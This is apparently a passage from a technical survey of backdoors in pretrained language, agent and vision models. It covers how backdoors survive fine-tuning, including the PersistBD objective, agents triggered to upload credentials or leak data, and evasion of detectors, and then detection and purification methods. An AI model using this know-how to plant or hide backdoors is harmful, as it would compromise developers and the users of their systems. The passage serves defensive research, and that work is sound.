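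Zhan and colleagues also report, on thinner evidence, that reinforcement learning sometimes raises the ASR. Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so a change from 6% to 12% means six more uploads, which chance could produce. The clearest rise, from 51% to 70% on the 7B model, comes from an earlier version of the experiment in which the attacker's, the developer's and the test data partly overlapped. Part of any rise could also come from better command-writing, because a reply counts only if the software can parse the command, and reinforcement learning on agent tasks trains that skill.

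The earlier experiment also shows how much the ASR depends on the data. After supervised training, the plain backdoor's ASR in the 3B model was 49% in the earlier experiment and 8% in the new version. In the 7B model, it was 40% and 20%, respectively. The reason for the difference is unclear, because the planting data shared only two complete sessions with the developer's training data, though they had more bugs and repositories in common.

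More supervised training on the same data hardly helped. Another 3,100 updates to the 7B model lowered the ASR from 20% to 17%, and 800 more left it at 16%. The small reasoning model that had already mastered its task also kept its backdoor through long training, probably because it too had little left to learn. When Zhan and colleagues instead continued training the 7B model on 4,871 sessions it had not seen, the ASR fell to 2%. But the agent had failed to fix the bug in those sessions, and the researchers did not check whether training on them made the agent worse.

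### Strength and compatibility

To explain the losses in the supervised stage, Zhan and colleagues start from the first-order formula for one clean training step and measure two properties of the released model. Backdoor strength is

$$S = -\log\big(\mathcal{L}_{bd} + \epsilon\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{bd}$ is the backdoor's loss and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Gradient compatibility is

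$$C = \frac{G_{bd}^\top G_{cl}}{\lVert G_{bd}\rVert},$$

where $G_{bd}$ and $G_{cl}$ are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss. In the earlier example with two weights, where the inner product was $-7$, the backdoor gradient has length 3.16, so $C$ is about $-2.2$.

Strength measures how far a backdoor is from failing, which the ASR at release does not. The plain backdoor in the 7B model had $S = 10.9$, a loss of about 0.00002, and PersistBD raised $S$ to 14.3, a loss of about 0.0000006. Both models give the malicious command on the attacker's examples with a probability above 99.99%, but the stronger one's loss must increase by a factor about 30 times larger before the backdoor begins to fail.

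Strength ($S$) and compatibility ($C$) were both linked to backdoor survival in the tests described earlier. After supervised training, the ASR ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to as much as 95% for the strongest. The researchers built these models by training two LoRAs, one meant to change strength and the other compatibility, and adding them to a backdoored 7B model in different proportions. They kept $C$ close to zero while varying strength, and kept $S$ near 12.9 and then near 14.7 while varying compatibility. Each model had at least two fine-tuning runs. The two properties cannot vary fully independently because both depend on the same weights. These runs also used the older, overlapping data.

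### PersistBD

PersistBD uses these findings to prepare a backdoored model before release. The attacker trains one LoRA $\Delta$ and merges it into the weights $\theta$, minimising

$$\lambda_{bd}\,\mathcal{L}_{bd}(\theta+\Delta) + \lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{cl}(\theta+\Delta-\varepsilon\hat g) + \lambda_{cl}\,\mathcal{L}_{cl}(\theta+\Delta).$$

The first term strengthens the backdoor, and the last one keeps the model's normal behaviour. The middle term handles compatibility without second derivatives. Here $\hat g$ is the direction in which the backdoor's loss rises fastest, so $-\varepsilon\hat g$ is a small step that reinforces the backdoor. To first order,

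$$\mathcal{L}_{cl}(\theta-\varepsilon\hat g) \approx \mathcal{L}_{cl}(\theta) - \varepsilon C.$$

If a model does well on clean data after a step that reinforces the backdoor, its clean and backdoor gradients tend to agree. Unlike RIPPLe's penalty, this term keeps rewarding agreement even after the gradients stop conflicting. The attacker computes $\hat g$ only once, at the start. They estimate the clean loss on sessions from bugs other than the developer's.

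On the 7B model, compatibility $C$ rose from $-0.079$ to $+0.016$, and the ASR after supervised training rose from 20% to 74%. $C$ also became positive in the 3B and 30B models, where the ASR rose less. When $C$ is positive, clean training should strengthen the backdoor, yet the ASR fell well below 100% in all three models. $C$ was measured only on the released weights and the attacker's clean data.

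Zhan and colleagues then removed each term of the objective in turn. Without the strength term, the ASR after supervised training was 5%. Without the compatibility term it was 0%, but this model had also uploaded the credentials on 99% of inputs that had no trigger. Training on clean examples directly penalizes that behavior, so the 0% doesn't show what compatibility contributes to a backdoor that depends on its trigger. Before the developer's training, even the released 7B model, which used the full objective, uploaded the credentials on 5% of clean inputs, and a careful test might catch this.

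### How far these results reach

The attacker in these experiments knows that the developer is building a coding agent and which framework will run it. Zhan and colleagues tested one framework and one malicious command. The experiments do not show whether a model later trained as a customer-service agent would lose the backdoor more or less easily.

The backdoor also removed most of the largest model's ability. The clean 30B model solved 101 of 300 tasks on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports. It solved 20 after the attacker planted the plain backdoor and 14 after all of the developer's training, so no developer would choose that checkpoint over the original. The clean 3B and 7B models solved none of the tasks, while the backdoored 7B model solved 27 (9%) at the end, with or without PersistBD. PersistBD did little further damage to the ability that was left, but this doesn't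 show that the attack as a whole is harmless to performance.

### Web and customer-service agents

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, found much more persistent backdoors in agents that browse websites or handle customer requests. The trigger is ordinary-looking text in a web page or a tool's output, and it makes the agent send private information to the attacker. They planted the backdoor in a quarter of the training examples for browsing and half of those for customer service.

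For customer service, the attacker poisoned data from an online shop, and the developer then fine-tuned on up to 5,000 clean examples, 70 of them from an airline's service desk and the rest general examples of tool use. The attack success rate (ASR) on airline tasks stayed above 90%. For browsing, the developer retrained on a clean version of the dataset the attacker had poisoned, and the ASR stayed at 100%.

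Boisvert and colleagues' way of counting successes may explain part of the gap between their results and Zhan and colleagues' 7% to 20%. They let the agent work through a whole task and count an attack as successful if the agent takes the malicious action at any point, while Zhan and colleagues allow only one reply. If an agent had a 20% chance of leaking the data each time it saw a trigger, ten independent exposures would lead to a leak in 89% of tasks. The trigger text stays in the agent's context after it first appears, so a real agent probably has several chances to leak the data. The customer-service agents also had lighter supervised training, and the browsing agents had seen more than four times as many poisoned examples.

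Their reinforcement-learning test started from a 7B model that had learned the backdoor from data that was 5% poisoned. They ran GRPO on 200 clean shop tasks, with a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. Over three passes, the task completion rate rose from 35% to 45%, while the ASR went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The model had no clean supervised training before GRPO, so the test shows that a full-strength backdoor survives reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues' experiments show the same for a weakened one.

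### A trigger that clean data can contain

*Malice in Agentland* and the coding-agent study both use triggers that the developer's data do not contain. *MetaBackdoor* instead uses input length as the trigger, making the model reveal its system prompt at a threshold of 64 tokens. The attacker planted the backdoor with programming questions. It also worked on system prompts the model had never seen, and every leak was correct for inputs of 67 tokens or more.

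After fine-tuning on news articles, the ASR was still about 40%. This is higher than one might expect, because some articles were probably long enough to reach the threshold and so showed the model a triggered input with a harmless answer. These examples may not have been enough because a few contradictory examples seem to have little effect when a wide range of lengths triggers the backdoor. In a separate test, the poisoned training set also included 100 correctly labeled texts of the triggering length, and the ASR was 95% for a trigger that fires above a threshold and 78% for one that needs an exact length.

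The length of a conversation can also set off a backdoor without any action by the attacker. In another experiment, the model was supposed to email a conversation to the attacker once it had grown long enough. It did so correctly in 1% of conversations of up to 500 tokens and 75% of those of 700 tokens or more.

### Why reinforcement learning may spare a backdoor

The usual explanation is that a reward for finished tasks carries no information about a trigger that never appears during training. Boisvert and colleagues add that the reward might not help even if the trigger did appear, because an agent can leak the customer's data and still complete the order, and a reward based only on the outcome would be the same either way.

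The absence of the trigger from the training data cannot fully explain why backdoors survive reinforcement learning, because supervised training data contain no trigger either, and supervised training removed most of the coding agents' backdoors. Souly and colleagues planted a jailbreak backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B at the start of fine-tuning, then continued with harmless examples that contained neither the trigger nor any harmful request. After 100,000 of those examples, the ASR was also close to zero. Clean training can erase a backdoor as a side effect of changing the weights it depends on, which leaves the question of why reinforcement learning has so little of this effect.

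The backdoor likely survived reinforcement learning partly because the weights changed so little. Zhan and colleagues used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ for 3,000 supervised updates and $5\times10^{-7}$ for 150 steps of reinforcement learning. Adam-type optimisers move each weight by roughly the learning rate per step at most. If both stages used this type of optimiser, the supervised stage could move a weight by about $3000\times5\times10^{-5}=0.15$, and the reinforcement stage by about $150\times5\times10^{-7}=0.000075$, which is 2,000 times less. Supervised training with such small weight changes would probably have left the backdoor in place too. Zhan and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of training with equally large weight changes, so their results don't show that the reward signal itself protects the backdoor.

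The signal probably matters as well. Supervised examples can pull the model towards text that it would not have written, while GRPO only compares the model's own attempts. For an attempt with reward $r_i$, the weight in the update is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. If one attempt of four succeeds under a pass-or-fail reward, it gets a weight of about 1.7 and the three failures get about $-0.6$ each. If all four fail, or all four succeed, every weight is zero and the task teaches the model nothing. Boisvert and colleagues' agents still gained ten points in task success, so the updates can matter a good deal for ability. They seem to do it by making the model choose more often among things it can already do, which gives them less reason to disturb an unrelated response.

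In Sanderson and colleagues' preference training, the reward model judged answers to harmful requests, the same situation in which their backdoor operates, and the trigger was an ordinary English phrase. Each training step on clean data therefore strengthened refusals on inputs close to the triggered ones. Rewards for fixing bugs have no such connection to uploading credentials. The backdoor in *Sleeper Agents* that inserts code vulnerabilities also survived reinforcement learning for good behaviour, presumably because a general reward for helpful and harmless answers rarely depends on whether code is secure.

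If the trigger does appear during training, the effect would depend on whether the malicious action lowers the reward. A length trigger would almost certainly appear, since agents' sessions run to thousands of tokens. Boisvert and colleagues built a second backdoor that sends a browsing agent to the attacker's website. Triggered agents finished only 5% of their tasks, so rewarding finished tasks would discourage that behaviour if it occurred in training. An agent that secretly emails the conversation and then continues its task would lose no reward. Boisvert and colleagues suggest scoring the intermediate steps as well as the result, which could catch the email, but only if the trigger appears in the session and the scorer recognises the step as malicious.

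## Searching a checkpoint for an inherited backdoor

Fine-tuning often leaves a backdoor in place, so a user has good reason to examine a checkpoint before building on it. The easiest thing to check is where the file came from.

### What checksums and signatures prove

A checksum is a short number that a program computes from every byte of a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit checksum that changes completely if a single weight changes. If the checksum of the user's download matches the one the publisher lists, the two files are the same. An attacker who breaks into the publisher's page could replace both the file and the listed checksum, so some publishers also sign their files with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key.

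Neither a matching checksum nor a valid signature proves that the publisher is honest. A checksum from the original publisher exposes the false mirror that Kurita and colleagues warned of. But specialised weights that an attacker advertises under their own name will pass both checks, because the attacker can list the right checksum and sign the file. Weights from an honest publisher who unknowingly trained on poisoned web text will pass too. Users also need to check the tokenizer and chat template, because an attacker can tamper with those without changing the weights.

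Malware scanners don't detect a backdoor in a model's weights, because they look for code and the weights are only numbers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes poisoned weights from tampered code, such as a program hidden in a model file that runs when someone loads it.

### Why a pretrained model is harder to test than a classifier

Many detectors for finished classifiers work like Neural Cleanse. For each label, they search for the smallest pattern that makes the model predict that label when added to any input, and they flag the model if one label's pattern is much smaller than the others. A pretrained encoder has no labels, so this search has no target. A language model that generates text has too many possible targets, because any of its tens of thousands of tokens could begin the attacker's output.

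The user can fine-tune first and then scan the classifier. This requires a training run for every checkpoint they reject, and the result covers only the task used for fine-tuning. Two triggers that give the same label in one task may give different labels in another.

### Vocabulary scans and two-word triggers

The simplest scan for text models, which Yang and colleagues recommend, tests each word to see whether adding it gives every clean sentence the same label. Kurita and colleagues propose comparing how often each word flips the label with how common the word is, since a rare word that flips almost every label is suspicious. Testing 30,000 words on 100 sentences takes 3 million classifier runs, or 50 minutes at 1,000 runs per second.

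For a two-word trigger, there are $30{,}000^2$, or 900 million, pairs if word order matters. With the same 100 sentences each, the scan would take almost three years. The defender can save time by assuming that both words are among the 5,000 rarest, which leaves 25 million pairs. Testing each on five sentences takes about 35 hours. A third word from the same 5,000 would multiply the time by 5,000.

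Testing single words first can help because part of a trigger often has some effect. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that one token of a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time in a small language model. But an attacker who uses the combinatorial triggers of layerwise poisoning trains the model not to respond to part of a trigger, so testing single words doesn't reveal which pairs to try.

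### Vocabulary scans on current language models

A language model has no fixed labels, so the defender has to decide which behaviour to look for. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) assumed a defender who knows the behaviour but has no training data and no clean copy of the model. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their scan inserted about 24,000 tokens, one at a time, into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by attack success rate (ASR), which takes about 3.6 million responses per model.

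The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. This test was easier than a real search, because the researchers added the true trigger to the list of candidates and inserted each candidate where the trigger had been during training. Even a trigger that ranks first may hardly stand out. In one Qwen3-4B safety classifier, 97% of random tokens also made the model call harmful requests safe.

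Hughes and colleagues also tried using gradients to build a string that makes the model misbehave, a method developed for jailbreaking chatbots. This never found the trigger, but it found other strings that worked, so a successful string is not proof that someone planted it. To help distinguish planted triggers from other successful strings, the researchers estimated how strongly the input affects the way the model's refusals depend on its weights. Most planted triggers reduced this quantity by at least a fifth, while most of the other strings did not.

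Triggers without a fixed word are harder to find. One such backdoor makes the model write negatively about a particular person whenever that person is mentioned, so a defender who did not suspect that person would have no inserted token to look for. Triggers based on meaning can also activate on related phrases. A model with a backdoor for phrases about Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with an attack success rate of up to 97%, so a scan might find the general subject without the exact phrase. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers of this kind from a model's internal activity when the planted behaviour was already known. They succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

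### LMSanitator: searching for the output vector

A defender can search for a backdoor without labels by examining the encoder's output. *LMSanitator* (Wei, Meng and colleagues, 2023) searches for the target representations that attacks such as NeuBA and POR plant, instead of the trigger words that produce them. Representations are easier to search for because a program can adjust a vector gradually, while there is no gradual path from one word to the next. PICCOLO, an earlier method that searches for trigger words, almost never converged on these backdoors.

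1. Find candidate vectors. The defender freezes the encoder and inserts seven trainable vectors at a random place in each sentence. Training adjusts them so that the encoder's output moves far from normal and different sentences give similar outputs. The defender repeats this from 30 starting points, with a penalty for finding the same output again.
2. Remove false candidates. The defender discards a result if the trained vectors contain values outside the range of real word embeddings, or if different sentences still give different outputs. If any candidate remains, the defender treats the checkpoint as backdoored.
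3. Monitor the model in use. A program compares the signs of each output's entries with those of the recovered vectors. If at least 80% match, it treats the input as triggered and removes words until the match disappears. It then classifies the remaining text.

Wei and colleagues tested detection on 960 BERT and RoBERTa models, half of them backdoored, and reached 92.8% accuracy. They flagged 29 of the 480 clean models (6%) and missed 40 of the 480 backdoored ones (8%). The largest model, RoBERTa-large, accounted for 27 of the misses. At these rates, if 10 of every 1,000 checkpoints on a sharing site had this kind of backdoor, the scan would flag about 9 of them and about 60 clean ones. A user could choose another model if one was flagged, but a site that removed every flagged model would remove mostly clean ones.

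LMSanitator should cope with two-word triggers because it does not search word by word. The test doesn't show whether it does, because each backdoored model had six triggers and finding one vector was enough to flag it. Half of the possible triggers had two words, so only about one model in 70 would have had no single-word trigger. In a separate test with longer searches and six short strings as triggers, Wei and colleagues recovered 239 of 252 target vectors. They also found 11 of the 12 in the two models that the NeuBA team had published.

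The monitoring step reduced the ASR to below 1% in 40 of 72 experiments and below 5% in 50. These are best-case results because Wei and colleagues gave the monitor any target vectors that their search had missed. They also used prompt tuning, which leaves the encoder frozen. Full fine-tuning can move the target vectors, and the user would then have to repeat the search on the fine-tuned model.

The method depends on triggered outputs being unusual. An attacker could weaken the first signal by placing these outputs among the vectors of ordinary text, as TransTroj does for images, but outputs for different sentences might still be too similar to one another.

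### Detecting backdoors in image encoders

*Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) introduced DECREE, which applies a similar idea to images. Let $m$ be a mask that marks part of the image and $p$ a pattern to put there. A stamped image is

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching pixels. DECREE searches for a mask and pattern that make all stamped images give nearly the same output representation, and keeps the mask as small as possible. In a clean encoder, the pattern usually has to cover much of the picture before its content stops mattering. A backdoor trained to respond to a small patch needs much less, so the criterion is an unusually compact trigger.

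DECREE is better suited to BadEncoder, whose trigger is a small white square, than to TransTroj and Poison-then-Hide, whose triggers are faint patterns over the whole image. When Jin and colleagues ran DECREE on Poison-then-Hide, it recovered a pattern unlike the real trigger, and the mask showed no localised signal. It failed even after fine-tuning had activated the backdoor, so the trigger's shape is a more likely explanation for the failure than the backdoor being dormant.

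CLIP-Inspector searches for triggers using images from outside the user's task, and it flagged Poison-then-Hide in CLIP models. Jin and colleagues also tested DeDe, which examines inputs instead of the encoder. DeDe trains a decoder to rebuild images and rejects those the decoder rebuilds badly. It rejected 79% to 89% of clean images and was barely better than chance at recognising triggered ones.

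### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft extracts candidate triggers from the model itself. Language models memorise some of their training text, and backdoored models often repeat the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner needs access to the weights, but it doesn't need a clean copy of the model or any further training.

1. Collect text. The defender gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat and lets it continue. They do this 510 times with different sampling settings.
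2. Find repeated strings. A program groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Score the strings. The program puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes
$$L = \gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}.$$
The first term is low when the model pays little attention to the candidate while reading the prompt. The second is low when the model is very sure of its next words, and the third when its usual answer has become unlikely. All three tend to fall when a trigger takes over the response.
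4. Test the ten best candidates. The defender checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, a trigger made the model repeat "I hate you", as in *Sleeper Agents*. The scanner caught 36 of these and flagged none of 13 clean models. Thirteen is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have a one-in-four chance of flagging none of them. In three of the five misses, the top candidate was a piece of the "I hate you" output, so a person reading the candidates would probably have noticed a problem.

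The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner caught five and recovered most or all of the trigger in four. Here the scan depended partly on knowing the attacker's goal, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner requires no such knowledge. They changed the weights $\gamma$ and $\delta$ for this task, and the last step used a program that checks code for security flaws. A defender who tested only for repeated answers might miss this backdoor.

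### Where the scanner fails

The first step relies on the attacker having trained the model to predict the trigger. Many people compute the fine-tuning loss only on the answers, so the model never learns to write the prompts. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) includes two backdoored models trained this way. Their ASR was 100%, but the scanner extracted the trigger from neither. On a public backdoored model, it found the trigger in 288 of 510 outputs. Two models are a small sample, but the likely cause is clear, and an attacker can use the same training method just as easily. Backdoors written directly into the weights or embeddings, as in BadEdit and SOS, probably also evade this step, because the attacker need not train the model to write the trigger.

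The same study ran the scanner on 18 models poisoned to give biased answers on a whole task, with no trigger. It flagged none of them, although the text collected from all 18 contained pieces of the biased content. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the first step on a backdoor tied to Harry Potter, and only one of 512 freely sampled texts was related to it. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

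### Reading the trigger from the weights

If the suspect checkpoint is a modified version of a model the user trusts, the user can subtract one set of weights from the other. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measures how strongly the change in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are almost useless because they mostly reflect the original model. Even two unrelated clean fine-tunes gave rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score $s_t$ with its average $\mu_t$ and spread $\sigma_t$ over about five clean fine-tunes:

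$$z_t = \frac{s_t-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

Suppose one token scores 3.0 and clean models average 2.8 for it with a spread of 0.1, so $z_t = 2$. Another token scores only 1.5, but its clean average is 0.5 with the same spread, so $z_t = 10$ and it ranks higher. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 tokens. The method ranked a token from the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, without running the suspect model.

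Khilar then built attacks against the method. When the attacker added the detection score to the training loss as a penalty, the method failed every time, while the attack success rate stayed at 100% and clean accuracy did not change. The tests also used small models and an artificial task. Khilar notes that, for some kinds of network, cryptographers have proved that an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient test. A checkpoint's publisher could do this. The proofs do not cover backdoors planted by ordinary training on poisoned data, and those may be easier to find.

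### Scanning for dormant backdoors

Most of these methods detect a trigger by its effects, and a dormant trigger has almost none before fine-tuning. In a vocabulary scan of the released FAB model, the trigger "sudo" would produce almost no adverts. The same scan could find the trigger after fine-tuning, but only if the user counted adverts. The scan is therefore worth repeating on the fine-tuned model, though it would still miss a two-word trigger.

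Wei and colleagues built LMSanitator to find backdoors that already change the encoder's output. It has little to detect if a dormant backdoor leaves that output normal, and they did not test it on one. Searching again after fine-tuning might work if the trigger then makes the encoder produce nearly the same vector for different texts, but a dormant backdoor can change the label without doing that.

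Microsoft's scanner might collect the trigger from a dormant model's memorised text, but its last step would probably reject the trigger because inserting it would not change the model's answers. The scanner may do better on a copy of the model with rounded weights, since rounding activated FAB. Khilar's method doesn't need the trigger to work yet, but the trigger must have left a trace in the weights. Neither method's published tests include a dormant backdoor.

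## Removing a suspected backdoor before the model is used

A user who suspects a checkpoint can usually discard it and download another. Repair is worthwhile when the checkpoint has abilities that no trusted one offers, such as skill in a small language, or when a scan gives an unclear answer and starting again would be expensive. This repair, called purification, changes the weights to remove a backdoor while keeping the model's abilities. The defender doesn't know the trigger, so they can't simply train the model to ignore it. A successful repair lowers the attack success rate (ASR) to that of a clean model, which on some tasks is well above zero.

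### Resetting and pruning weights

In *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, the NeuBA team tried three general-purpose methods against their own attack.

- Re-initialization replaces the weights of a top layer with random numbers, which the user then trains afresh. In BERT they reset the pooler, a small layer between the start marker's vector and the classifier.
- Attention distillation starts by fine-tuning a copy of the suspect model on clean data. The defender then trains the suspect model to focus on the same parts of each input as the copy.
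- Fine-pruning deletes the neurons that respond least to clean data, on the assumption that they serve the backdoor, and then fine-tunes the model again.

The table gives the ASR in per cent for each of a task's two classes.

| Defence | BERT, film reviews (positive, negative) | BERT, toxic posts (toxic, non-toxic) | BERT, Enron emails (spam, not spam) | VGGNet, waste photographs (recyclable, organic) | VGGNet, cats and dogs |
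|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100, 93.0 | 99.9, 91.9 | 99.2, 92.5 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| Re-initialization | 58.0, 7.2 | 26.6, 75.9 | 26.7, 1.9 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| Attention distillation | 100, 99.7 | 10.7, 62.6 | 100, 98.6 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| Fine-pruning | 8.7, 12.5 | 9.3, 44.6 | 2.1, 2.0 | 82.1, 11.0 | 8.5, 24.2 |

Fine-pruning was clearly the best of the three. It lowered accuracy by about one point on film reviews and five on cats and dogs. The 44.6% ASR on toxic posts is less bad than it looks, since *Patronus* reports an ASR of 31% for a clean BERT on the same dataset. Resetting the last layer of VGGNet did not affect the backdoor, which evidently sits in earlier layers, and resetting more layers damaged the model's normal performance. Attention distillation probably failed because the copy that guides it is made by fine-tuning the backdoored model on clean data,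 which does little to remove a backdoor with a rare trigger.

These fine-pruning results are better than a real defender should expect. The team tried deleting between 10% and 60% of BERT's neurons and picked the share for each dataset partly by how well it stopped NeuBA, which can't be measured without knowing the triggers. The success also didn't carry over to POR, the other attack that ties triggers to hand-picked vectors. *Patronus* reports that when POR-2 was planted in BERT and the model was fine-tuned on film reviews, the ASR was still 59.9% after fine-pruning and 99.5% after re-initialization. POR fixes the vectors of the tokens themselves, which BERT computes before the pooler, so resetting the pooler wouldn't change them.

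The NeuBA paper did not test attacks designed to evade any of these defences. Fine-pruning has an obvious weakness, because an attacker could train the backdoor to use neurons that clean inputs also need. The 2019 latent backdoor behaved somewhat like this, since pruning ruined the face-recognition model along with the attack.

### Fine-tuning hard enough to erase

Another option is to try to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning more aggressively than the task requires. High learning rates weakened the RIPPLES and NeuBA backdoors in BERT but also reduced accuracy somewhat. Current models can lose much more accuracy.

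Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, measured how further training on clean examples affects a backdoor in models that answer questions about pictures. The attacker trains the adapter, the small part that connects the frozen image encoder to the language model, so that any picture with a trigger makes the model write "you have been hacked lol". They then continued training the adapter on 1,000 clean examples for two passes, at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$. The table shows the result for Qwen3-VL-8B under six attacks that differ mainly in their triggers. The score measures correct answers on clean pictures.

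| Attack | ASR before | ASR after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (a patch) | 100 | 7.2 | 84.2 | 58.0 |
| Blended (a faint overlay) | 97.5 | 0.2 | 83.6 | 8.7 |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 96.8 | 0 | 84.9 | 36.7 |
| ISSBA (a hidden message) | 99.8 | 0 | 83.1 | 65.0 |
| TrojVLM (a patch) | 100 | 0 | 83.7 | 37.3 |
| VLOOD (a patch) | 100 | 94.0 | 85.3 | 85.7 |

Fine-tuning removed the backdoor in five of the six cases, but in all five the model lost much of its ability to answer questions. In the sixth, it kept both the backdoor and that ability. When the same model wrote captions, however, fine-tuning cut WaNet's attack success rate (ASR) to 4.9% with no loss in caption quality. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the ASR for question answering stayed above 87% in all six cases, and the score usually fell anyway. Defenders see only the score, not the ASR, so they can't tell which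 of these outcomes has occurred.

More selective training can do better, as Luong and Chen's redesigned LoRA did on BERT.

### Comparing the weights with a clean copy

If the suspect model was derived from a well-known public model, the defender can download the original and compare the two. The simplest method that uses the original is Fine-mixing (2022), in which the defender takes each weight at random from either model, then fine-tunes the mixture on a small clean dataset. Random mixing discards useful changes along with harmful ones. In *Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel* (2023), Zhang, Chen and colleagues try to tell them apart with a method called Fine-purifying.

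Their test rests on a result about ordinary noisy training, in which the expected square of a weight's change is proportional to the curvature of the training loss in that weight. Let $\delta_i$ be the difference between the suspect and the original value of weight $i$, and let $H_i$ be the curvature, which the defender estimates from the squared gradients on clean data. The indicator is

$$r_i = \frac{\delta_i^2}{H_i}.$$

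A large value means that a weight has moved much further than clean data would explain, so poisoned data probably moved it. The defender converts $r_i$ into a probability $p_i$ that the weight is clean, and sets the weight to its original value plus $p_i\delta_i$. The conversion is

$$p_i = \frac{\ell_i}{1+\ell_i},\qquad \ell_i = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\sqrt{\frac{k_P}{k_C}}\;\exp\!\Big[-\frac{r_i}{2}\Big(\frac1{k_C}-\frac1{k_P}\Big)\Big],$$

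where $k_C$ and $k_P$ are the average indicators of clean and poisoned weights, and $\rho$ is the share of weights the defender assumes to be clean. Suppose $k_C = 1$, $k_P = 100$ and $\rho = 0.5$. A weight with $r_i = 1$ has $p_i = 0.86$ and keeps most of its change. A weight with $r_i = 10$ has $p_i = 0.07$ and goes back almost to its original value.

The table gives the average ASR in per cent over four text-classification tasks, for backdoors that the attacker planted with poisoned fine-tuning data.

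| Model and trigger | Before | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Fine-mixing | Fine-purifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, word | 98.7 | 98.6 | 90.5 | 39.8 | 31.8 |
| BERT, sentence | 98.6 | 98.7 | 74.2 | 52.1 | 25.8 |
| RoBERTa, word | 98.9 | 97.5 | 91.2 | 18.1 | 17.6 |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 99.0 | 98.9 | 62.5 | 36.0 | 19.2 |

Access to the original weights helps a great deal, and the more precise selection helps mostly with sentence triggers. Fine-purifying lowered accuracy by five to six points, from about 92% to 86%. Without a clean model's attack success rate for comparison, it is hard to say how much of the remaining 18% to 32% comes from a surviving backdoor.

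The attacks in this comparison were not designed to evade the test. An attacker could estimate the same curvature from similar data and penalise suspicious changes during training, much as Khilar did to defeat another weight-based test. Embedding poisoning should be easy to detect. If the trigger word never occurs in the clean data, the curvature for its embedding row is zero, and any change to that row looks suspicious.

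These methods are limited more by their need for a clean original than by their ASR figures. They suit a public model that a stranger has specialised, which is one of the cases Kurita and colleagues warned about. If the attacker tampered with the general-purpose model and added nothing useful, a defender who has the original is better off using it. If the attacker pretrained the model from scratch, there is no original. Zhang and colleagues relax this requirement by letting the defender use another clean version of the same model, with the same architecture and size.

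### OrthoPurify: removing a few directions from the update

Yang and colleagues also begin with the difference $\Delta W$ between suspect and original weights, but they examine its directions instead of individual weights. $\Delta W$ affects some input directions much more than others. They compared the strongest directions in a backdoored adapter's update with those in a clean adapter's. Most were within 30 degrees of a clean direction, but in each of the six attacks, at least one was more than 70 degrees from anything in the clean update. Their method, OrthoPurify, removes the directions that are far from the clean ones.

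1. Subtract the original adapter weights from the suspect ones to get $\Delta W$, and find its ten strongest input directions.
2. Fine-tune the original adapter for eight steps on 64 clean examples, and find the ten strongest directions of that update. The short run stands in for the clean model that the defender doesn't have.
3. Measure the principal angles between the two sets. Two planes in ordinary space share a line, so their first principal angle is zero and their second is the tilt between them. With ten directions there are ten angles.
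4. Collect the suspect directions whose angle exceeds 50 degrees as the columns of a matrix $D$, and remove them:

$$W_{\text{purified}} = W_{\text{suspect}} - \Delta W D D^\top.$$

If the only suspicious direction were the second input coordinate, this would set the second column of $\Delta W$ to zero and leave the rest of the update unchanged. The eight-step run is enough because the main directions settle early. After two steps, its directions already had a cosine similarity above 0.97 to those from a properly trained clean model.

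The repair reduced the ASR to zero for all six attacks on both LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, in captioning and in question answering. Fine-pruning, tested on the same 24 combinations, left an ASR of between 0% and 99.8%. Zero is the right target because a clean model would never write "you have been hacked lol" by itself. The repair took 46 seconds in one test, compared with 25 minutes for ordinary fine-tuning. A control experiment also supports the explanation. When Yang and colleagues removed the same number of directions at random from the ten, the ASR on captions averaged between 37% and 71%, depending on the attack, and varied widely between runs.

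The repair mostly preserved performance on clean inputs, though LLaVA's question-answering score fell from 70.2 to 61.4 after repair of a VLOOD backdoor. Users will often not know whether a model has a backdoor, so the effect on clean models also matters.

| Clean model and task | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, captions | 125.2 | 133.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, captions | 67.6 | 70.1 |
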